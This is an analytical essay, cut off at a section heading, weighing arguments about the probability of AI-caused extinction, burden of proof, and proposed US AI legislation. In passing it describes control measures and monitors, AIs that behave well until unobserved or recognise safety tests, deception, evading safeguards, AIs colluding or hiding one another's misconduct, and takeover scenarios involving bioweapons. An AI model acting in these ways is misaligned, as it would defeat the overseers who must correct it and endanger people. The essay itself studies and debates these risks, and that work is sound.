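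Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people would notice an AI's dangerous goals long before it had much power. Their example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the words too literally and ran through traffic or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies hand over important decisions only after a system has done well with less important ones, so a system without common sense would never get access to the world's resources.

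This is a strong answer to the old worry that an AI will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker answer to the worry that an AI will understand them, have other goals, and behave well until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect deception as well as commit it, and point out that defenders can look inside the system they are testing.

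Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every test takes place while people can still correct the AI, but what matters is how it behaves once they can't, so developers would have to get it right on the first try. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this depends on AI becoming dangerous in a sudden leap, for which the book offers little argument. If abilities grow gradually, less dangerous systems will fail first and do less harm, and developers can learn from those failures. How useful those lessons are depends on whether later systems fail for the same reasons.

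Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk could turn out to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The estimate for a speculative risk can still be high. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 40% should estimate it at 20% until better evidence arrives.

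### Intelligence without power

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with concerned forecasters mainly about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale from mice to humans to machines, and that power is what matters anyway. Like Henrich, they trace humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains, and they count AI among those tools.

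Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their diagram of the danger, ability leads to power, and power leads to a loss of control. Concerned researchers tend to assume that nobody can prevent a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They borrow methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access its job requires, shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit, and using simpler AI systems to monitor more capable ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI this way doesn't seem particularly hard, and that an AI couldn't remove external limits by improving its own design.

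A person or company could remove those limits, however. A business that lets an AI agent approve payments without review will save money, and a general who requires human approval for drones' actions may lose to one who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business and that regulation can help. But they leave out military AI because they say it involves classified abilities and needs its own study. A forecaster who relies on their argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that armies won't give AI dangerous powers.

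The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at tasks such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 did this easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each skill.

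That is good evidence that AI ability is general, and Pinker's earlier expectations look poor. His point about experiments is stronger. A system can't work out the result of a drug trial by reasoning alone, and some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is. This would slow an AI down in any field where theory and simulation aren't enough, including weapons design.

Games give a misleading impression of how much raw ability achieves. MIRI cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like Go, because in most, extremely fast calculation gives little advantage and chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

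In an earlier reply, Alexander argued that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were never talking about unaided brains, since people improve by using tools, including AI. This makes their position harder to test, because people who may use any AI can always match it by copying its answers. In chess, they acknowledge, the person in a human-AI team can do little better than defer to the machine, and a person in that position isn't much of a safeguard.

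The prediction about persuasion is more useful, because an AI might need human helpers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people in existing tests are persuaded to make only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, so the tests can't show whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. But an AI might get help without persuading anyone to act against their own interests. It could pay people, hide the purpose of the work, or give each person a harmless-looking part of it.

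### Hands and factories

An AI in a data center depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. The concerned participants saw computer networks, bribery and blackmail as substitutes for robots. These could give the AI a great deal of influence, but it would still need people.

Concerned writers have taken this problem seriously in their published scenarios. In the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gets people to work for it, and keeps most of humanity alive until machines can do their jobs. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes a similar ending from *AI 2027*, a forecast by Alexander and several others. In that ending, a superintelligence first provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty. It then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, kills almost everyone with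 biological weapons, and sends drones after the survivors.

Pinker finds such stories hard to believe, and a detailed story is always less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. But the order of events makes sense, because an AI that needs power station workers has a strong reason to keep them alive. Deliberate extinction would probably have to wait until robots could run mines, factories and the power grid. People might well build those robots because they are profitable.

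The need for robots should therefore lower a forecast of extinction by 2036 much more than one for 2100. It also does little to prevent a loss of control, since an AI could give orders to human workers for decades. An AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or that wrongly thinks it can manage alone, might still kill people before it has anything ready to replace them.

### Many AIs, together or apart

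Some skeptics expect that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody could keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, told Fridman that permanent safety is like a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

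*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the two interviews and traces the conflict to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a network of good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures applies to dangers that nobody can recover from. Yampolskiy's standard of perpetual safety is stricter than a forecast for this century requires. A control system with a 0.01% chance of failing each year wouldn't meet it, but would have a better than 99% chance of lasting to 2100.

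The protection that comes from having many AI systems depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are 1,000 powerful systems, each with a 0.1% chance of having a dangerous goal. If their goals are independent, the chance that at least one system is dangerous is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, but there would usually be only one or two, with more than 990 others available to stop them. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, the chance that any is dangerous is only 0.1%, but if one is, they all are, and no safe system is left to stop them.

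So variety makes small failures likely and total failure unlikely, while copying does the opposite. Real AI systems probably fall somewhere in between, because a handful of companies train most of the leading models with similar methods and data. Even a large majority of good systems may not be enough if a single system can release a virus faster than hundreds of others can produce a vaccine.

The balance of power between countries is somewhat reassuring, since rivals have often avoided war for fear of the damage. But *AI Survival Stories*, in a reply to critics, argues that deterrence requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power, and people may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. AI systems could still deter one another, but it is less clear that people would benefit. European powers kept one another in check for centuries while dividing up much of the rest of the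 world.

AIs with different goals could also find it easier to bargain with one another than with people. Even rival AIs could defeat humanity, just as the conquistadors fought among themselves and still won. But an alliance against humanity would have to form without any member reporting it to people, and a system that did report it might earn more trust and resources. A forecaster who expects many different systems, and expects people to still be able to reward the honest ones, has good reason to lower their estimate.

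### Designed, selected and sold

Pinker's oldest argument, which he makes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, is that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots want power because of how natural selection shaped the human brain, and that an intelligent system with a different origin needn't want it.

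But AI could also evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems would amount to natural selection and favor selfish ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in *Philosophical Studies* that AI development is more like breeding dogs, because people decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous. Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars have since warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and that he has submitted a reply.

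The comparison with breeding is better than the comparison with wild animals, at least for now. But breeders get what they select for, which isn't always what they want. People have bred dogs with faces so flat that the animals struggle to breathe. An AI company selects systems that score well on tests and please customers, and a system that hides its mistakes may do better on both than one that admits them.

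Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favor safety in many cases. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. They give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to recommend the most engaging posts, and the market didn't punish them much for any harm, partly because it was hard to prove what had caused it, whereas a car crash is easy to blame on the carmaker. If an AI's dangerous goals stay hidden until late, the market will have no reason to punish its developer before then.

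Pinker's argument also does not address instrumental convergence. An AI without any instinct for dominance might still take control of a power grid because its task required electricity. AI's different origin removes one reason to expect a struggle for power, which should lower estimates based on comparisons with rival animals more than estimates based on what AI companies train their systems to do.

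### What opponents disagree about

Koçak and her colleagues studied this disagreement on a larger scale, using 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarized what each guest said about the effects and risks of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their work. The researchers sorted premises into current or past facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions, and values.

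This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. The models compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones in 9,182 pairs and found contradictory conclusions in 82% of them. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

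| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Both sides generally thought extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about how AI works and what will happen. The method can detect disputes over values, since these made up about a third of disagreements over AI companions, where guests argued about what a real human relationship is.

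Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute over extinction as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behavior its makers can foresee and control, while pessimists see it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. The summary is helpful, but the arguments don't fit it neatly. The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is a claim about timing more than design. Fewer optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it.

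The sample consists of people whom one podcaster chose to interview, and guests may give different reasons in public from the ones that persuaded them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their check didn't test the harder judgment of where two arguments conflict. Still, the adversarial collaboration reached a similar result by a very different method, and its participants had weeks to bring up differences in values.

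If the disagreement is mostly about cause and effect, evidence could eventually reduce it. The table lists the evidence that would be most useful for each difference between AI and a rival species.

| Difference from a rival species | Effect on the estimate | What would show who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the AI's goals | Lowers it, by an amount that depends on how well the goals hold up in new situations | Whether AI systems behave the same when they have good reason to think nobody can check or correct them |
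| AI learns from human writing | Lowers extinction more than loss of control | Whether systems that describe human values accurately also act on them when doing so means failing a task |
| People can limit an AI's access | Lowers it a lot if the limits hold | Whether companies and armies keep the limits when removing them would pay |
| AI has no body | Lowers extinction in the next decade or so, with much less effect by 2100 | When mines, factories and power grids can run without human workers |
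| There will be many AIs | Lowers it if they are varied, raises the chance of total failure if they are near-copies | Whether systems from different developers share the same faults, and whether they expose or cover up one another's misconduct |
| People select and sell AI | Lowers it by removing an inherited drive to dominate | Whether AI systems resist shutdown without training that encourages it, and whether unsafe products lose customers before they do great harm |

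## Settling who has to prove what

Many arguments about whether AI resembles a rival species end without a clear winner, and each side then tends to think it wins by default. Rosenberg and colleagues saw this in the adversarial collaboration. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill off a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are. One concerned participant called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

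The choice of default can determine the final estimate. If the evidence is about equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, Bayes' rule leaves forecasters near where they started, at 0.1% or at 50%.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who bears the burden of proof. One said the concerned group does because it predicts a departure from historical precedent, and suggested that this was why the group relied on long theoretical arguments. Another accepted that explanation but said that forecasting is "not a sporting contest", so nobody should get credit for defending a difficult position well. This reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough.

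### A rule of debate, a prior or a rule for action

People use "burden of proof" to mean at least three things, and they often argue for it in one sense and then apply it in another.

In a debate, the burden of proof determines who has to give reasons first. Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, gave a classic account in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He compared the side without the burden to troops in a fort, who may be able to hold it against any attack but could lose if they marched out to fight. Whately warned that having this advantage doesn't make a view more probable. He gave the advantage to existing institutions, so anyone who proposes a change has to argue for it.

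Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to Whately's rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever argues for a change. Someone who forecasts human extinction is predicting a change, so the burden is theirs when the question is what will happen. When the question is what to do, the burden falls on developers who want to build superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and building it would also be a change.

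The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about priors. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to reach even odds. Calling a claim extraordinary gives it a low prior, which the forecaster still has to defend, usually with a reference class.

Treating the prior as a separate burden of proof can lead to double counting. If a skeptic starts at 0.1% and then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 2%. A skeptic who stays at 0.1% because the evidence wasn't extraordinary has counted the strangeness of the claim twice, first in setting the prior and then in refusing to update it. Concerned forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone who starts at 50% and sees equally strong evidence of safety should fall to about 5%, even though nobody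 has proved that AI is safe.

A rule for how to act differs from a rule for what to believe, because people often have to decide before they know. In *On Presumption* (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described presumptions as instructions to proceed as if something were true until there is enough reason to think otherwise. For example, a court can treat someone who has been missing for years as dead so that the family can settle the estate, without anyone having to believe that the person died. Ullmann-Margalit argued that a presumption can be justified by which mistake would be worse, as well as which outcome is more likely.

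Criminal trials show how far such a rule can depart from the probabilities. A jury has to acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if there is still reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means convicting only when guilt is more than ten times as likely as innocence, which is a probability above about 91%. A juror who put the probability of guilt at 80% would then acquit while still believing that the defendant was probably guilty.

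The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in 1953. He argued that people should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse.

Someone with a low estimate can therefore still want developers to prove that their systems are safe. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Conversely, someone with an estimate of 20% could oppose such a requirement if they expected only careful developers to obey it, leaving the most careless to reach superintelligence first.

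### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government has to justify its restrictions to the people they affect, and that it shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would force people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative risk. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to a company using such forecasts in its own decisions.

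Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a doubter that a probability is right: past cases, a reliable theory, and the forecaster's own judgment. They think AI extinction has no suitable past cases. A theory can sometimes replace them. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives exact odds of catching a burglar because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. But nobody understands AI development and politics well enough to calculate the odds of extinction this way.

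That leaves judgment, which people normally check against a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore never be corrected.

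Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. There could also be reasons for estimates to be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor set those aside because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, which in their view makes the burden of evidence "asymmetric."

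This is a reasonable demand to make of a government, but a rule for action doesn't show that the risk is low. If forecasters can't tell 1% from one in a million, they can't rule out 1%. One reader pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That prediction is about something equally unprecedented, so it needs a justification too.

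The principle about freedom doesn't clearly favor developers either. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and a company that builds it exposes them to the danger without asking them. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a restriction is certain and the danger is speculative. But the answer then depends on how speculative the danger is, which is what people disagree about.

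Their practical advice is to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is a good way to find policies that both sides can support, but it is too strict as a general test because it would rule out fire insurance, which loses money for everyone whose house doesn't burn down. The reader who raised the problem of uncertainty suggested also requiring that policies help if the risk is high.

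A low forecast may already assume that people will respond to the danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and expected to deflect it, they could put the chance of an impact near zero, but that estimate would not be a reason to leave the asteroid alone. Several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave low estimates partly because they expected people to react as AI became more threatening. If an estimate is low because it assumes new rules, it can't be used to argue against adopting them.

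### Hubinger's 10% and its critics

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade brought similar complaints to a much larger audience in September 2026. Gold (2026), a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that quoting a probability implies expertise and evidence that don't exist. Epidemiologists making predictions about COVID could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without attaching a number.

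In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many experts' answers doesn't help, because the average is as baseless as the answers themselves. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as scams that use faked videos of politicians. Her article gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although his post said "within the next decade".

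Gold and Shendruk are right that many readers will hear "10%" as a measurement, and a forecaster can fix this by explaining where the number comes from. But without a number, a claim like "AI poses serious risks" could mean 0.1% or 40%, so a reader can't tell whether two people who say it agree, and nobody can later show that either was wrong.

Gold's criticism of the people giving the warnings is weaker. He points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the argument, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar estimate. If nobody is an expert on extinction, long experience in computing doesn't make a person's reassurance reliable either.

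### What ignorance can't tell us

Some people go further and treat the lack of a good forecast as a reason not to worry. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes this fallacy as the argument that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that AI extinction is a "distant possibility" like every other future, and that society should go ahead with AI.

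Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and tested each attempt on an imagined hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One version relies on the very low base rate of things killing humanity. But no such ship has ever come, so it isn't obvious which base rate to use. Another version gives extinction about a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But the estimated risk would then fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for the ship's visit, such as wanting to buy uranium or convert people to an alien religion.

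A third version is to treat anything unproven as false. Alexander compares it to early statements that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus could spread between people. Researchers hadn't yet studied the question, but some doctors took the lack of studies as a reason to relax. They mistook a rule about what scientists may claim for an estimate of what was true.

This is a convincing criticism of inferring safety from ignorance, but it's less clear that it represents Cowen fairly. He also argued that people who think about disaster for long enough convince themselves it will happen, because destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future without it. A forecaster could accept this claim about bias as a reason to lower an estimate somewhat without assuming that all will be well.

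Alexander then comes close to the opposite mistake. He writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. This rule is harmless for made-up words, but it contradicts itself when applied to extinction. A person who claims to know nothing would give a 50% chance to extinction by 2050 and a 50% chance to extinction by 2100, which leaves no chance of extinction between those years.

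Alexander didn't use the rule himself. He estimated 33% at the time, and his main point was that anyone who gives another number has to argue for it. Nobody is completely ignorant about whether humanity will die out, because people know something about how many humans there are, where they live and what has killed large numbers of them. This knowledge doesn't determine a number, but it makes the question very different from one about bloxors, so ignorance alone can't justify either 0.1% or 50%.

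### Whether there is time for proof

Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI but has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concern. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumors about a defendant, even though a rumor can be real evidence, because a system that admitted rumors would convict too many innocent people. Scientists likewise ignore some good arguments so that people with different priors, biases and financial interests can agree on what remains.

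Cotra thinks looser standards would do more harm than good in most areas of policy. She expects that if governments started acting on speculative arguments, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

But these standards take a long time to meet. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to roughly eighty years later. She believes a similar delay with AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

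She gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In a randomized trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. By the time this result was widely known, the experiment no longer worked. When her colleagues tried to use it to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

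That example concerns productivity, and a study of dangerous behavior might hold up better. Cotra is hopeful about such research. She points out that people once argued about whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run without supervision, and that there are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late, although she doesn't say how likely that is.

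Her comparison with courts also explains why a strict standard of proof shouldn't determine a private estimate. A juror who votes to acquit can still think the defendant probably did it, and could reasonably decline to hire that person as a babysitter. A scientist can likewise refuse to call AI extinction an established risk and still put it at 10%. Officials have to decide which standard applies to each measure, and it would be odd to demand as much evidence for funding a study as for shutting down an industry.

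### Putting the burden on builders

People who want developers to prove safety often compare AI with engineering. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quotes an early example from 2001, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. Both are conservative, but they protect against different mistakes. The essay argues that AI researchers often predict modest effects from AI, as the accountant would, when they should be planning like the engineer.

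An engineer may design a bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic, but a forecaster who predicted that much traffic would be wrong about most bridges. Yudkowsky's advice is likewise a reason to design AI to remain safe even if it becomes much more powerful than expected, but it gives no reason to raise estimates of how powerful AI will be.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that no developer could now show that superintelligence would be safe, and they want an international ban on building it. Stuart Russell has reached a similar conclusion, for a different reason, about agents that plan over long periods. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he and four colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argued that a capable enough agent of this kind might recognize a safety test and behave well until the test ended, so passing would prove little. They proposed that governments prohibit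 developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

Other industries already work under this kind of burden. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and it killed about a hundred people. The law had not required the company to test the medicine for safety. The following year, Congress made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, a rule that people could support without believing that most new drugs are deadly.

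A drug company can test a drug on a few thousand people and stop if they get sick. If Russell is right that tests can't show whether the most capable AI agents are safe, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban, and supporters of that requirement should defend it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for a narrower kind of proof. They want developers to limit what an AI can do, and an engineer can check whether a system has access to a bank account without knowing its goals.

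A ban would also harm people if AI would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because they all carry some risk. Anyone who wants to put the burden of proof on AI's builders therefore has to say how much proof is enough, which depends on how much harm waiting would do.

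### When a small risk justifies a delay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay a new AI system until its developer provides better evidence of safety. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that this system, released now, would kill everyone.
- *L* is the number of lives lost if it does, say 8 billion.
- *r* is the share of the risk that the delay would remove.
- *C* is the cost of the delay, say 4 million lives that the system's medical discoveries would otherwise have saved.

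The delay saves *p × r × L* lives on average and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (r × L)

All of these numbers are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Smallest risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| None, or the delay adds risk | No level of risk is enough |

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.2% and expects the delay to halve it should support the delay. Another who puts the risk at 4% but expects the delay to remove only a hundredth of it, perhaps because a foreign rival would release a similar system anyway, should oppose it. Neither would be making a mistake, even though their risk estimates seem to imply the opposite positions. We can therefore infer little from someone's p(doom) about which policies they should favor unless we also know what they expect those policies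 to achieve.

The threshold also depends on how much harm the precaution would do. If the delay would lead to 40 million deaths, every figure in the table becomes ten times as high. Research would do far less harm than a halt, so a much smaller risk can justify it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. That is easier to accept than the claim that a 1% chance justifies stopping AI development.

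People can misuse this calculation in two ways. One is to insert an estimate for the whole century instead of for a single release. The skeptics' median of 0.12% covers every AI system built before 2100, so the risk from one release would normally be far lower. The other is to make the loss so large that the probability no longer matters. Counting a trillion future people as well as those alive today lowers the threshold in the top row from 0.1% to about 0.0008%, and with enough future people, almost any story of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

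They say that a 1% risk of losing billions of lives, if the estimate were sound, would call for drastic policies even counting only people alive today. That is why they object so strongly to a number without a method behind it. But a government still has to decide even if it has no number, and if it allows the release, it is acting as if the risk were below the threshold, whether or not anyone has written the threshold down.

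### Where current rules put the burden

Most existing rules for advanced AI require developers to explain what they are doing but not to prove that it is safe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company can meet that duty by describing its precautions, even if they aren't good enough.

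Advocacy groups have asked Congress to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that incidents and whistleblower accounts from that summer showed that AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

Three bills before Congress in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter *Transformer*. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in the fall.

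| Proposal | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers must meet government safety standards, and government evaluators test models before companies use them internally or release them |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations help check it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations evaluate models, but developers face no binding federal safety standards |
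| Anthropic's draft | The government can block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of major harm |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on developers most plainly, since they can't release a model without approval. But Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is the kind of delay that Cotra worries about and that the law is meant to address. However, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

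Anthropic's draft bill would put more of the burden of proof on the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details from Politico, which obtained the text. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Extinction would far exceed the casualty threshold, but the danger would also have to be "imminent". That would be harder to show, because an AI that behaves well until it no longer needs to would not look like an imminent danger to anyone.

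Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and saw the company's business interests behind it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been promoting them to federal and state lawmakers since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, yet the draft placed a heavy burden on the regulator. Someone could defend that combination by arguing that regulators would block useful models too readily, but the company also stood to gain from it.

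Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a different arrangement on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would have to put adequate safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Labs would therefore bear the burden of proof one step at a time and wouldn't have to prove today that every future system will be safe. How heavy that burden is depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If labs judge their own safeguards, they also decide whether they have met the burden.

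Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. A waiting period gives researchers time to find a problem, but the company can go ahead afterward even if no one has shown that there isn't one.

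## Breaking the claim into steps

A common way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to list the things that would have to happen first, assign each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Two people who are equally unsure about every step can get 2% and 98% from this method, even though it looks neutral.

Each probability has to be conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is

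P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Ignoring the conditions can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose storms hit an island one day in ten and stop both the plane and the ferry, which otherwise always run. Each has a 10% chance of not running. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that nobody can leave on a given day. The true chance is 10%, because any storm that stops the plane also stops the ferry.

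### Six steps to a catastrophe by 2070

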